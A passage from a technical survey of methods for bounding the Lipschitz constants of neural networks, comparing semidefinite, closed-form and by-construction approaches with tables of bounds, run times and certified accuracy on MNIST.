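For AlexNet, Zou and colleagues found an upper bound of order $10^3$ and a largest local estimate of order 1. The ratio of output change to input change measured on ImageNet images was of order $10^{-3}$. These figures are for squared norms. Taking square roots to convert them to ordinary Lipschitz constants gives roughly 30 for the upper bound, 1 for the largest local estimate and 0.03 for the measured ratio.

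The gap between the last two values is consistent with a correct local estimate. A local Lipschitz constant measures the response in the most sensitive direction, while the difference between two photographs is usually spread over many directions that the network barely amplifies. The local estimate is based on particular images, so the true global constant could be between about 1 and 30.

### Training, depth and scale

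The bounds in the GLipSDP table vary much more between networks than between methods on any one network. All five MNIST classifiers have test accuracies between 96.0% and 99.2%, yet their lowest bounds range from 7 to nearly 100 million. With a margin of 10, the bound of 7.04 for 2C2F guarantees a radius of 1.0, compared with 0.44 from the norm product. For 4C3F, the same margin gives a radius of only about 0.00001, even after the improvement by a factor of 29. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius is far smaller than a change of one brightness step (1/255) in a single pixel.

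The training method also affects a network's bound. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, tends to produce small layer norms like those in the backbones. Fazlyab and colleagues found lower LipSDP bounds for networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations than for networks with standard training.

The robustness that a Lipschitz bound guarantees also depends on the classifier's margins. Halving every weight in a ReLU network with $L$ linear layers and no biases divides the true constant, the semidefinite bound, the norm product and the margins by $2^L$. The predictions and guaranteed radii therefore don't change, and neither does the ratio between the two upper bounds. Weight decay improves the guarantee only if it lowers the Lipschitz bound by a larger factor than the margins. The GLipSDP comparison includes accuracies and bounds but no margins, so we can't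 tell from it which of the seven classifiers has the largest certified radii.

The table shows no clear trend with depth, although semidefinite methods should do better on deeper networks because they can use the misalignment between layers at each additional activation. The method has to cut larger networks into more pieces, and each cut discards information that would have made it more accurate than the norm product. For 6C2F, the deepest of the ordinary convolutional networks, the calculation took almost two and a half hours and lowered the bound by 28%.

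## Faster estimators for deep networks

Several methods are faster than GLipSDP and more accurate than the norm product. The fastest can bound the Lipschitz constant of a 100-layer fully connected network in a fraction of a second. However, most accept a convolution only as an unrolled matrix, so their cost and bounds again depend on image size.

### LipLT

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, the 2023 paper with the mistaken claim about LipSDP's multipliers, also introduced a method called LipLT. It splits each activation into a linear part and a smaller remainder. For ReLU,

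$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z| ,$$

and the remainder $\tfrac12|z|$ has Lipschitz constant $\tfrac12$. Any activation with slopes in $[0,1]$ splits the same way, because subtracting $\tfrac12z$ leaves slopes between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For two linear layers with an activation between them, the triangle inequality gives the bound

$$\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\| .$$

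The first term takes account of any cancellation between the two layers, which the norm product ignores. For deeper networks, let $m_k$ be the bound for the first $k$ linear layers and the activations between them. Then $m_1=\|W_1\|$ and

$$m_k=2^{-(k-1)}\|W_k\cdots W_1\|+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}2^{-(k-j)}\,\|W_k\cdots W_{j+1}\|\,m_j .$$

The coefficients add up to 1 and no term exceeds the norm product, so the bound can't exceed the norm product. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$, $W_2W_1=0$ and the bound is 1, which is exact. For the earlier pair of diagonal matrices, with norm product 4 and true constant 1, the bound is 2.5.

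The recursion also works for convolutions with stride 1. Two such convolutions in a row are a single convolution with frequency response $F_2F_1$, so we can replace each norm in the recursion with a maximum over all frequencies. The resulting bound holds at every image size and needs no semidefinite program. For the edge detector $|u(i)-u(i-1)|$, the two responses cancel and the bound is 2, which is the correct limit. As with CLipSDP, the bound still holds with cropping, because a cropped value acts like an activation with slope 0.

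A network with $L$ linear layers requires $L(L+1)/2$ norms, or 5,050 for 100 layers. The experiments below don't include LipLT, so they don't show how it ranks on deep networks.

### ECLipsE

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, work through LipSDP's large inequality one layer at a time, starting from the input. After activation layer $k$, the method passes on a matrix $M_k$ with

$$\Delta w_k^\top M_k\,\Delta w_k\le\|\Delta x\|^2$$

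for every pair of inputs, where $\Delta w_k$ is the change in that layer's output. This matrix corresponds to $X_k/\rho$ in GLipSDP. At the input, $M_0=I$. To get from one layer to the next, subtract the slope inequality $2\Delta w_k^\top\Lambda_k(W_k\Delta w_{k-1}-\Delta w_k)\ge0$ from the quadratic form of $M_{k-1}$ and minimize over $\Delta w_{k-1}$. This gives

$$M_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k\Gamma_k\Lambda_k,\qquad \Gamma_k=W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top ,$$

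and after the last linear layer the Lipschitz bound is $\sqrt{\|\Gamma_L\|}$. (The multipliers in the ECLipsE paper are twice the $\Lambda_k$ used here.)

Every diagonal $\Lambda_k$ that keeps $M_k$ positive definite leads to a valid bound. ECLipsE chooses the one that minimizes $\|\Gamma_{k+1}\|$, which would be the best choice if the network ended at the next linear layer. It finds this choice with a small semidefinite program:

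$$\max_{c,\,\Lambda_k}\;c\quad\text{with}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2\Lambda_k-c\,W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}&\Lambda_kW_k\\W_k^\top\Lambda_k&M_{k-1}\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

ECLipsE solves for $c$ and one multiplier per neuron in each layer, so a layer of 64 neurons has 65 unknowns, while GLipSDP's $X_k$ alone has 2,080. But ECLipsE keeps the values from earlier layers fixed, so its bound can be slightly above LipSDP's when there is more than one hidden layer.

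The closed-form variant, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver. It uses a single multiplier per layer, $\Lambda_k=I/\|\Gamma_k\|$, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of $M_k$ as large as possible but does not depend on the next weight matrix. The eigenvalues of $M_k$ then lie between $1/\|\Gamma_k\|$ and $2/\|\Gamma_k\|$. Using the lower value in every direction gives the norm product, so each activation layer can improve on the norm product by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. With two hidden layers, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is therefore at least half the norm product.

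Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on networks with random weights and allowed up to 15 minutes to compute each bound. The table shows results for two networks with 100 neurons per layer.

| Method | 20 layers: bound | Time | 100 layers: bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 0.346 | – | 95.3 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 | 0.07 s | 74.6 | 0.19 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.310 | 210 s | no result | – |
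| ECLipsE | 0.276 | 36 s | 57.7 | 189 s |
| LipSDP | 0.276 | 789 s | no result | – |

On a network with 50 layers of 40 neurons each, choosing the multipliers one layer at a time loosened the bound very little. ECLipsE's bound was 137.4, compared with 137.0 for LipSDP.

ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast improve less on the norm product as the layers get wider. In networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound rose from 62% of the norm product with 20 neurons per layer to 91% with 1,000. ECLipsE's rose from 38% with 20 neurons to 77% with 200. Trained weights may behave differently, but the trend is discouraging for convolutional networks, whose unrolled layers are usually much wider than these.

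### The cost of unrolling

For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani derive a computational complexity of order $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. In an unrolled convolution, $m$ is proportional to the number of pixels. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples $m$, which multiplies the computation by 256 for ECLipsE and by 64 for ECLipsE-Fast.

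ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit on a network with 50 layers of 300 neurons, and a convolutional layer with eight channels on a 6×6 image already has 288. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. But for 64 channels on a 56×56 image, a single dense $M_k$ would have 200,704 rows and take about 320 gigabytes of memory. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest handling convolutions by unrolling them and leave methods tailored to convolutions for future work.

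For stride 1, ECLipsE-Fast can avoid unrolling. Its multiplier is the same at every pixel, so under circular padding the recursion separates by frequency:

$$M_k(\omega)=2\lambda_kI-\lambda_k^2\,F_k(\omega)M_{k-1}(\omega)^{-1}F_k(\omega)^*,\qquad\lambda_k=\Big(\max_\omega\|F_k(\omega)M_{k-1}(\omega)^{-1}F_k(\omega)^*\|\Big)^{-1}.$$

Each $M_k(\omega)$ has only one row per channel. Taking the maximum over all frequencies, not just those that fit one image, gives a bound that holds for every image size and for zero padding. For the edge detector, this bound is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, between the norm product of 4 and the true limit of 2. This bound is untested on trained networks, and a grid search for the maximum would need the correction for peaks between grid points.

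### A wider family of closed forms

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* generalizes ECLipsE-Fast by choosing the multipliers differently. The matrix $M_k$ is positive definite exactly when

$$\Lambda_k^{-1}\succ\tfrac12\Gamma_k ,$$

so every simple way of finding a diagonal matrix larger than $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ leads to another closed-form bound. The paper proposes four, each with an adjustable constant $c$. The table leaves out the layer index and gives the bounds for two classifiers trained on MNIST, with three layers each, and for a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons.

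| Variant | Multiplier of neuron $i$ | MNIST, 100 neurons | MNIST, 400 neurons | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | $1/\|\Gamma\|$ | 18.79 | 19.92 | 74.57 |
| SN | $c/\|\Gamma\|$ | 17.40 | 19.04 | 74.57 |
| GC | $c/\sum_j\lvert\Gamma_{ij}\rvert$ | 18.23 | 21.38 | 67.64 |
| GCS | $c\,q_i/\sum_jq_j\lvert\Gamma_{ij}\rvert$ | 17.71 | 19.92 | 91.33 |
| Shift | $1/(\tfrac12\Gamma_{ii}+c\,\|\tfrac12\Gamma-T\|)$ | 17.32 | 18.92 | 74.40 |

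SN, GC and GCS allow any $c$ between 0 and 2, while Shift needs $c>1$. GC uses the Gershgorin circle theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix by sums along its rows. GCS first rescales the rows and columns by positive numbers $q_i$, which the paper sets to $\Gamma_{ii}$. Shift handles $T$, the diagonal part of $\tfrac12\Gamma$, exactly and then bounds the rest by its norm.

The two small networks from earlier show why no single rule is best. For $|x|$, ECLipsE-Fast gives $\sqrt2$, while SN gives $\sqrt{2/c}$, which approaches the true constant of 1 as $c$ approaches 2. For the pair of diagonal matrices, ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.87, while GC with $c=1$ gives exactly 1 because it can weight the two neurons differently.

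The random network appears to be the same one that Xu and Sivaranjani used, since the ECLipsE-Fast bounds match. If so, GC closes about two fifths of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE, and it does so without a solver. On the MNIST classifiers, the best variant improved on ECLipsE-Fast by 3 to 8%. The best $c$ varies. SN used 1.3 on MNIST, but on the random networks 1.3 gave a worse bound than $c=1$. The paper recommends computing all the bounds for several values of $c$ and keeping the smallest, which is always valid.

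It also points out that power iteration needs only products with $M_{k-1}^{-1}$, not the inverse itself. This could help with the sparse matrices of unrolled convolutions, at least for the variants that use norms, though GC and GCS need the individual entries of $\Gamma_k$.

### Bounds near one input

A local Lipschitz constant applies only to inputs within some distance $\delta$ of a chosen input $x_0$, where many activations may have a fixed slope. The margin formula still works with a local constant, but the radius it guarantees is at most $\delta$.

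*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses the matrices from the ECLipsE recursion to find these slopes. The number $\sqrt{(\Gamma_k)_{ii}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant from the network's input to the input of neuron $i$, so on the chosen region that neuron's input stays within $\delta\sqrt{(\Gamma_k)_{ii}}$ of its value at $x_0$. If this range excludes zero, a ReLU neuron is always on or always off, and its slope interval shrinks from $[0,1]$ to a single value. Smooth activations such as tanh get a narrower slope interval.

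Let the diagonal matrices $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$ contain the lower and upper slopes of the layer. The recursion becomes

$$\begin{aligned}X&=M_{k-1}+2W_k^\top D_\alpha\Lambda_kD_\beta W_k,\\M_k&=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k(D_\alpha+D_\beta)W_kX^{-1}W_k^\top(D_\alpha+D_\beta)\Lambda_k ,\end{aligned}$$

which is the previous formula when all slopes lie in $[0,1]$. The method alternates between the two steps, using each new $M_k$ to find the slopes of the next layer. As in ECLipsE, there is a choice between one multiplier per neuron, one per layer and a closed form.

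For example, LipSDP's bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ was 2, but within $\tfrac12$ of $x_0=1$ the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the local bound is 1. Unlike the global methods, the local method uses the biases, because they help determine each neuron's value at $x_0$.

For a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the norm product was 31 billion, while the gradient norm at $x_0$, a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, was 0.0015. The most accurate variant's bound dropped sharply at $\delta=1/25$ and approached the gradient norm as $\delta$ shrank further. The paper also reports local bounds more than ten million times smaller than LipSDP's, but LipSDP's bounds are global, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is more accurate for the same task.

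Xu and Sivaranjani tested local bounds on 20 images, using an MNIST classifier trained to have small gradients. The average certified radius was 6.14 times as large as with the norm product. A local bound has to be calculated separately for each image, unlike a global bound.

Localizing the bound conflicts with keeping the calculation independent of image size. CLipSDP and GLipSDP can use one set of multipliers and one storage matrix for the whole image because a channel's slope interval is the same at every pixel. In a particular photograph, a channel may be active along an edge and inactive in the sky, so its slope intervals depend on position. A method could still use one inequality by giving each channel the smallest interval that covers all its pixels, but for ReLU that interval is $[0,1]$ as soon as the channel is active at one pixel and inactive at another. Suppose a network applies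 $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ at every pixel of an image with both positive and negative values. The local constant is 1 for a small enough region, but the shared intervals bring the bound back to 2. Separate intervals for each pixel would keep the bound at 1 but would tie the calculation to one image and its size.

### Training with the norm product

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, by Xu and Sivaranjani with two colleagues, argues for using the product of the layer norms during training. If training limits this product, a gap between it and the true Lipschitz constant means the network uses only part of the constant it is allowed. Optimization can then favour weights with a smaller gap, which leaves less room for improvement by a bound that takes more computation.

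Part of the gap in ordinary networks comes from arbitrary scaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but can make the norm product as large as we like. The best rescaled product is

$$\min_{D_1,\dots,D_{L-1}}\|W_LD_{L-1}\|\,\|D_{L-1}^{-1}W_{L-1}D_{L-2}\|\cdots\|D_1^{-1}W_1\| ,$$

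where the $D_k$ are positive diagonal matrices. For the pair of diagonal matrices this gives the true constant of 1. It doesn't help with $|x|$, where the two neurons cancel because of their signs, and the product stays at 2. In a convolutional network, one scaling factor per channel would keep the bound independent of image size.

On an MNIST classifier with three layers and a width of 100, the norm product was 26.78. Rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling thus achieved slightly more than half of ECLipsE's reduction. According to the paper, the difference almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer. However, ECLipsE-Fast compares better on speed because it needs no optimization, and it gave 18.79 on a similar network.

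Other causes of looseness affect semidefinite methods too. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$ always returns zero, but its norm product is a million. LipSDP can't give a smaller bound, because its bound must also hold for the identity activation. Biases cause a similar problem because they determine whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same input. The paper constructs networks with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons whose true constant ranges from 0 to the order of $d$ when only the biases change.

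To fix this, it replaces each activation with the pair $(\cos x,\sin x)$. The derivative of this pair always has length 1, so no neuron can go permanently flat. A bias only shifts the phase, and the weights can do the same by mixing the cosine and sine differently, so separate biases are unnecessary. Cosine and sine have slopes in $[-1,1]$, and for an elementwise activation with that slope interval, LipSDP's bound equals the best rescaled norm product, so solving the semidefinite program doesn't tighten the bound further.

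In classification, networks trained this way had lower cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) for most tested Lipschitz limits than four alternatives, including layers based on semidefinite conditions. The paper also trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, with a Lipschitz limit of 1 in a learned norm. Its method had the lowest reconstruction error at every compression level, 12 to 24% below principal component analysis, the standard linear method. These experiments changed the activation, the training procedure and the bound together, so they support the combination and not the norm product alone. The method also doesn't make the norm product accurate for ReLU networks already trained without such a limit.

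### Scaling compared

In the table, $d$ is the image width and $L$ is the number of linear layers. The entries for methods that use frequency responses assume stride 1 and a fixed frequency grid. The ECLipsE papers and the 2025 generalization report no tests on convolutional networks, so the growth with image size listed for these methods is derived from their computational complexity for fully connected layers.

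| Method | Convolution | Growth with image size | Growth with depth | Largest network in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | frequency response | none | $L$ norms | ResNet50 |
| Rescaled norm product | frequency response | none | $L$ norms per step | 3 layers of 100 neurons |
| LipLT | products of frequency responses | none | $L(L+1)/2$ norms | not included |
| ECLipsE | unrolled | $d^8$ | linear | 100 layers of 160 neurons |
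| ECLipsE-Fast | unrolled | $d^6$ | linear | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons |
| 2025 generalization | unrolled | $d^6$ | linear | 100 layers of 160 neurons |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | unrolled, with slopes for each pixel | $d^6$ to $d^8$ | linear | 70 layers of 120 neurons |
| GLipSDP | state equations | none before the dense head | linear | 18-layer residual network with 16 channels |

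## Training networks that satisfy the bound by construction

LipKernel trains convolutional networks that satisfy a Lipschitz bound fixed before training. It computes every kernel from free parameters, using formulas whose output always satisfies the layer-wise inequalities that GLipSDP uses to check kernels. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the free parameters without a semidefinite solver, and the network satisfies the bound at every step. The bound on the convolutional part holds for every image size.

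Earlier methods imposed the inequality as a constraint during training. Wang and Manchester (2023) report in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that the weights satisfying a prescribed bound form a non-convex set, and that the projections or barrier functions needed to enforce the bound became a bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons.

### Fully connected layers

For a fully connected layer with an activation, a Schur complement turns GLipSDP's inequality into

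$$X_k+\Lambda W X_{k-1}^{-1}W^\top\Lambda\preceq2\Lambda .$$

The right side acts as a budget. The weights use part of it, and the rest becomes $X_k$, which the next layer needs to be as large as possible. To divide the budget, one needs matrices $U$ and $V$ with $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$. The Cayley transform produces such a pair from any square matrix $Y$ and any matrix $Z$ with the same number of columns:

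$$M=Y-Y^\top+Z^\top Z,\qquad U=(I+M)^{-1}(I-M),\qquad V=2Z(I+M)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists, because the symmetric part of $I+M$ is $I+Z^\top Z$. Write $X_{k-1}=L_{k-1}^\top L_{k-1}$ and set

$$W=\sqrt2\,\Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top L_{k-1},\qquad L_k=\sqrt2\,U\Lambda^{1/2}.$$

Then $X_k=L_k^\top L_k$ is exactly what remains after accounting for the weights. The first layer uses $L_0=\gamma I$, where $\gamma$ is the prescribed bound. The last layer has no activation and uses $W=V^\top L_{k-1}$. Wang and Manchester prove that this construction can produce a fully connected network if and only if the network satisfies LipSDP's inequality.

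The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$ illustrates the construction. With $\gamma=1$, $\Lambda=I$, $Y=0$ and $Z=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the formulas give $W_1=(1,-1)^\top$ and make $X_1$ the $2\times2$ matrix of ones. In the last layer, $Z=(1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ gives $W_2=(1,1)$. The construction guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, although the product of the weight matrices' norms is 2.

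### From free parameters to a convolution kernel

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, extended the construction to one-dimensional convolutions. Start from the state-space matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ of the layer. The inequality for a convolution with an activation has the same form as the fully connected one, with $(C\;\;D)$ in place of $W$ and

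$$F=\begin{pmatrix}P-A^\top PA&-A^\top PB\\-B^\top PA&X_{k-1}-B^\top PB\end{pmatrix}$$

in place of $X_{k-1}$. The formulas need $F$ to be positive definite, which depends on the storage matrix $P$. With $T=P^{-1}$, this requirement is equivalent to $T-ATA^\top-BX_{k-1}^{-1}B^\top\succ0$. Setting the left side equal to $H^\top H+\varepsilon I$, with any matrix $H$ and a small $\varepsilon>0$, gives an equation with the solution

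$$T=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}A^j\big(BX_{k-1}^{-1}B^\top+H^\top H+\varepsilon I\big)(A^\top)^j .$$

Control engineers call such a sum a controllability Gramian. It adds up the effects that earlier inputs can have on the state. The sum ends after $r$ terms because the state stores only $r$ pixels.

For images, $T$ must have separate blocks $T_1$ and $T_2$, and the corresponding equation has no general solution formula. Pauli and colleagues found one for LipKernel by using the zero block $A_{21}=0$ in the compact Roesser model. Because the rightward state $x_2$ does not depend on the downward state $x_1$, the one-dimensional formula gives $T_2$ from $A_{22}$, $B_2$ and a free matrix $H_2$. The method then treats $x_2$ and the current pixel as inputs to $x_1$. Their combined effect is

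$$\hat X=A_{12}T_2A_{12}^\top+B_1X_{k-1}^{-1}B_1^\top+G\,(H_2^\top H_2+\varepsilon I)^{-1}G^\top,\qquad G=B_1X_{k-1}^{-1}B_2^\top+A_{12}T_2A_{22}^\top ,$$

and a second sum of the same kind, with $A_{11}$ in place of $A$ and $\hat X$ in place of $BX_{k-1}^{-1}B^\top$, gives $T_1$.

This calculation needs $A_{12}$ and $B_1$ in advance, so LipKernel makes them free parameters. Together they contain every row of the kernel except row 0, or six of the nine weight matrices in a $3\times3$ kernel. The storage matrices adapt to any values in these rows.

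Row 0 of the kernel, which is in $C_2$ and $D$, comes from the Cayley transform. Let $F_1$ be the block of $F$ that belongs to $x_1$, $F_2$ the block for $x_2$ and the input, and $F_{12}$ the block that couples them. Then

$$(C_2\;\;D)=C_1F_1^{-1}F_{12}-S^\top V^\top R,\qquad L_k=US\Lambda ,$$

where $S$ and $R$ are matrix square roots obtained by Cholesky decomposition:

$$S^\top S=2\Lambda^{-1}-C_1F_1^{-1}C_1^\top,\qquad R^\top R=F_2-F_{12}^\top F_1^{-1}F_{12}.$$

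(In the printed theorem $Z$ has $c_{\text{in}}$ rows, but the product requires $c_{\text{in}}(r_2+1)$.) The formulas now give the whole kernel, and $L_k$ goes to the next layer. If average pooling follows, $L_k$ is first divided by the pooling layer's Lipschitz constant, so averaging over non-overlapping $2\times2$ windows doubles $L_k$. The first fully connected layer receives one copy of $L_k$ for each remaining pixel.

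We can trace these steps for the earlier kernel with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, followed by ReLU, with a prescribed bound of 4.

1. Row 1 is free, so set $A_{12}=1$ and $B_1=-1$. The first layer has $X_0=16$.
2. Choose $H_2$ so that $H_2^2+\varepsilon=1/16$. Then $T_2=1/16+1/16=1/8$, and $P_2=8$.
3. The combined effect on $x_1$ is $\hat X=1/8+1/16+1/16=1/4$. With $H_1^2+\varepsilon=1/4$, this gives $T_1=1/2$ and $P_1=2$. These are the storage values found by hand.
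4. Now $F_1=2$, $F_{12}=0$, and $F_2$ has 6 on its diagonal and 2 off it. With $\Lambda=1$, $S^2=2-\tfrac12=\tfrac32$.
5. A vector $V$ of squared length $1/3$ in the right direction gives $(C_2\;\;D)=(-1\;\;1)$, which is row 0. This leaves $U^2=2/3$ and $X_1=U^2S^2=1$.

A longer $V$ would make row 0 larger but would tighten the limit on the next layer's weights. At $V^\top V=1$, row 0 is $\sqrt3$ times as large and $X_1=0$, so the next layer's weights would have to be zero.

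### Conditions beyond the inequality

LipKernel does not reach every kernel that the matrix inequality allows. Requiring $F\succ0$ with a margin $\varepsilon$ excludes only limiting cases. The choice of multipliers is more restrictive, because $S$ exists only if $2\Lambda^{-1}$ is larger than $C_1F_1^{-1}C_1^\top$. LipKernel ensures this by setting

$$\frac1{\lambda_i}=\varepsilon+\delta_i^2+\frac12\sum_j\big|C_1F_1^{-1}C_1^\top\big|_{ij}\frac{q_j}{q_i}$$

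with free numbers $\delta_i$ and $q_i>0$, which is the rescaled Gershgorin rule of the GCS variant with extra slack. The absolute values discard information about signs. Suppose that three channels share one multiplier $\lambda$, and that $C_1F_1^{-1}C_1^\top$ has 2 on its diagonal and $-1$ elsewhere. The largest eigenvalue is 3, so any $1/\lambda$ above 1.5 would do, but the rule requires more than 2.

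Maximum pooling adds stronger restrictions. GLipSDP already needs a diagonal $X_k$ for these layers, and LipKernel also satisfies the inequality with equality, so the part of the budget that remains after the weights' contribution must be exactly diagonal. For a $1\times1$ kernel in the first layer, this makes the rows of the weight matrix orthogonal, so two channels can't respond to similar colours. The published formula also limits the number of output channels to the number of input channels times the kernel width. On a grey image, a first layer with a $3\times3$ kernel could have at most three output channels. The inequality itself requires neither orthogonal rows nor this limit on channels.

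### Layers held to norm 1

A common alternative is to keep every layer's norm at or below 1, so that the product of the norms is at most 1. Orthogonal layers do this by preserving lengths, while almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers divide the weights by an easily computed upper bound on their norm. In GLipSDP's terms, both set every $X_k$ to the identity, so the layers cannot offset higher sensitivity in one direction with lower sensitivity in another.

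Constraining each layer's norm to at most 1 limits the functions a ReLU network can represent. In a network with one hidden layer and a single input and output, each neuron adds the product of its two weights to the network's slope, scaled by an activation slope in $[0,1]$. If both weight vectors have norm at most 1, the absolute values of these products sum to at most 1. The network's slopes at two points can therefore differ by at most 1, so it cannot represent $|x|$, whose slopes are $-1$ and $1$. The same limit explains an example by Pauli and colleagues, in which a small tanh network certified at a bound of 1 fits a cosine much better than its counterpart with norm-1 layers.

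Wang and Manchester measured this effect by fitting a square wave, because a network fits the wave's jumps best when it uses the steepest slope the bound allows. Their Sandwich layers use the fully connected construction above, rearranged so that each layer has Lipschitz constant 1. SLL layers are residual layers that each satisfy their own semidefinite condition. The table gives the largest slope found, as a percentage of the prescribed bound, for networks with eight hidden layers.

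| Prescribed bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 1, the individual AOL and orthogonal layers nearly reached their limits, but the complete networks did not. The product of the norms of the Sandwich network's weight matrices was 65.9, although the network's Lipschitz constant was at most 1.

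### Fourier-domain kernels and inference time

Sandwich and orthogonal convolutions use circular padding and apply the Cayley transform separately to the frequency response at each image frequency. For an image $s$ pixels wide, a Sandwich layer needs $s(\lfloor s/2\rfloor+1)$ matrix inverses, which is 544 for $s=32$ and 131,584 for $s=512$.

The inverses also spread the kernel across the image. For example, the filter $[1,-\tfrac12]$ has only two weights, but its inverse has infinitely many, $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\dots$. On a ring of pixels, these weights wrap around and fill the ring. The trained layer must therefore use either a kernel as large as the image or Fourier transforms. Its guarantee also holds for only one image size, because the construction controls only the frequencies that fit that size. LipKernel instead returns an ordinary small kernel, which standard software can apply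 to any image with zero padding.

Pauli and colleagues timed single layers with random weights on a notebook computer. They varied the image width from 8 to 512 pixels with 32 channels, and the number of channels from 10 to 500 on 32-pixel-wide images. LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. Sandwich and orthogonal layers were two to three orders of magnitude slower, taking from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds. Their times rose significantly with image size and channel count. Kernel size had little effect on any method's time.

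The timings probably overstate the unavoidable gap, because Pauli and colleagues count the matrix inverses as part of inference. These inverses depend only on the weights, so one could compute them once after training. Every image would still need its own Fourier transforms.

### Accuracy on handwritten digits

Pauli and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST images enlarged to $32\times32$ pixels. Each network had two convolutional layers with $4\times4$ kernels and 16 and 32 channels, then dense layers of 100 and 10 neurons. One version used convolutions with stride 2, and the other used stride 1 with average pooling. They left AOL, which doesn't support stride, out of the strided tests, and left Sandwich and orthogonal layers out of the pooled tests. All values are averages over three training runs of 20 epochs.

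In the table, "measured" is the largest amplification found by search, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.14 or 0.42. The last column gives accuracy under a gradient-based attack of radius 2.

| Version | Method | Bound | Measured | Clean | Certified, 0.14 | Certified, 0.42 | Attacked |
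|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strided | Orthogonal | 1 | 0.960 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% | 65.2% |
| Strided | Sandwich | 1 | 0.914 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 76.5% |
| Strided | LipKernel | 1 | 0.952 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 72.2% |
| Strided | Orthogonal | 2 | 1.744 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% | 66.0% |
| Strided | Sandwich | 2 | 1.703 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% | 74.0% |
| Strided | LipKernel | 2 | 1.703 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 66.1% |
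| Strided | Orthogonal | 4 | 2.894 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% | 56.0% |
| Strided | Sandwich | 4 | 2.969 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 63.3% |
| Strided | LipKernel | 4 | 3.110 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| Pooled | AOL | 1 | 0.926 | 88.7% | 85.5% | 77.2% | 49.2% |
| Pooled | LipKernel | 1 | 0.759 | 91.7% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 57.2% |
| Pooled | AOL | 2 | 1.718 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 80.4% | 46.6% |
| Pooled | LipKernel | 2 | 1.312 | 94.9% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 53.8% |
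| Pooled | AOL | 4 | 2.939 | 95.9% | 92.4% | 76.3% | 37.0% |
| Pooled | LipKernel | 4 | 2.455 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 75.7% | 36.8% |

LipKernel had lower clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack than Sandwich layers at every bound. It had higher clean and certified accuracy than orthogonal layers at every bound, but its accuracy under attack was 6 percentage points lower at a bound of 4. It always had higher clean accuracy than AOL, but its certified accuracy at the larger radius was lower for bounds of 2 and 4.

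All the prescribed bounds are within a factor of 1.7 of the measured values, much closer than the norm products of the ordinary MNIST networks discussed earlier. In the networks with pooling, LipKernel's bounds were looser than AOL's. The measured values were 61 to 76% of the bound for LipKernel and 73 to 93% for AOL. The pooling layers alone can't explain the difference, since both methods used the same ones.

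The attack results are less reliable than the certificates. An unconstrained strided network with a measured constant of 221.7 still classified 61.9% of images correctly at radius 2 and 59.6% at radius 3. Such a small drop suggests that the attack often missed damaging perturbations.

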